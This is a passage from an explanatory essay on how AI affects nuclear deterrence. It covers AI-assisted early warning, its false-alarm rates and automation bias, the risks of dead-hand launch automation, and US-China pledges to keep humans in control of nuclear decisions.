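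A defender that fears such a breakthrough may act before it has proof. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Pimpale lists such sabotage among the defender's options, along with larger arsenals and a treaty. He warns, however, that attacks on data centers could start a war and that the leading country would have little reason to sign a treaty. Fear of a breakthrough could make governments rely more on launch on warning even if the attacker never gained the ability to disarm them.

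### AI on the defender's side

The defender can use AI to recover some of the time lost to a faster attack. The quickest American chain of command described earlier takes 12.5 minutes, including three minutes to judge whether the warning is real. If AI cut that judgment to a few seconds, the chain would take about 9.5 minutes. In an attack that reached the silos in 12 minutes, the president would then have about 2.5 minutes to decide instead of none. A president who wanted radar confirmation would gain much less, because AI cannot make radar detect a missile before it rises above the horizon.

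Agahi describes several ways to make the judgment better as well as faster. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect unusual behavior in a sensor. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that human analysts might miss. A tool that detected faulty equipment might have exposed the bad circuit of June 1980 sooner.

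But AI would also make mistakes. In 1979 and early 1980, American duty officers held about 2,470 routine conferences a year. If AI had judged each of those events and wrongly reported an attack once in 10,000 times, it would have produced a false alarm about every four years. Engineers can test the software on past launches, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train it partly on simulations. An article in Foreign Affairs gives false outputs and spoofing as reasons to keep humans in control of early warning.

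People may also be less willing to doubt a computer's answer when it is stated confidently. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls this automation bias and expects it to be worse under stress. Agahi thinks AI may lack the political and military context that people can use to judge a warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Today's models can discuss such context, but it may be harder to prove that they would weigh it correctly in a situation that has never happened. A separate human assessment, made before anyone sees the AI's answer, would reduce the danger but use up some of the time that AI saves.

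### Pressure to automate the launch

If an attack left no time for a human decision, a government might be tempted to take humans out of the launch decision. Goldstein and Salib think a state afraid of AI-assisted decapitation might give launch authority to more people or build a "dead hand" that would fire unless someone regularly signaled it not to. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because these would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

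Automation may also make threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which British members of parliament and the general public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia, with Russia threatening a nuclear attack on countries that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A survey about an imaginary crisis cannot show what a government would do in a real one, but the result suggests why a state might want such a system for more than retaliation.

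Automatic launch on warning would save the silo missiles from a disarming strike, but any undetected software error could start a nuclear war. At the illustrative error rate above, such an error would occur once every four years. A dead hand that waited for nuclear explosions would be much less likely to fire by mistake, but it could launch only the weapons that survived the first explosions. A state with submarines at sea already has weapons that would survive, so it gains little from either system.

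### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, though not always in the same forum. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign a non-binding declaration in Seoul calling for such control. Two months later, Xi made the joint statement with Biden described earlier, which Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) judged helpful. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a broader declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

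Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

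The wording is vague. A president who had 30 seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation would be involved, but might have no way to question it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for turning the principle into operational safeguards. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that the United States, Russia and China are quickly adding AI to their nuclear systems without agreeing on what human control means in practice. Scharre and Depp give a less alarming account of the United States, where they think nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority than intelligence, planning and office work.

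Kimball proposes technical barriers against AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, regular reports on how armed forces use AI, and independent audits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems, which each could do without a treaty. Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would strengthen human control the most, because a leader who did not have to launch silo missiles before they were destroyed could take hours to check the AI's output.
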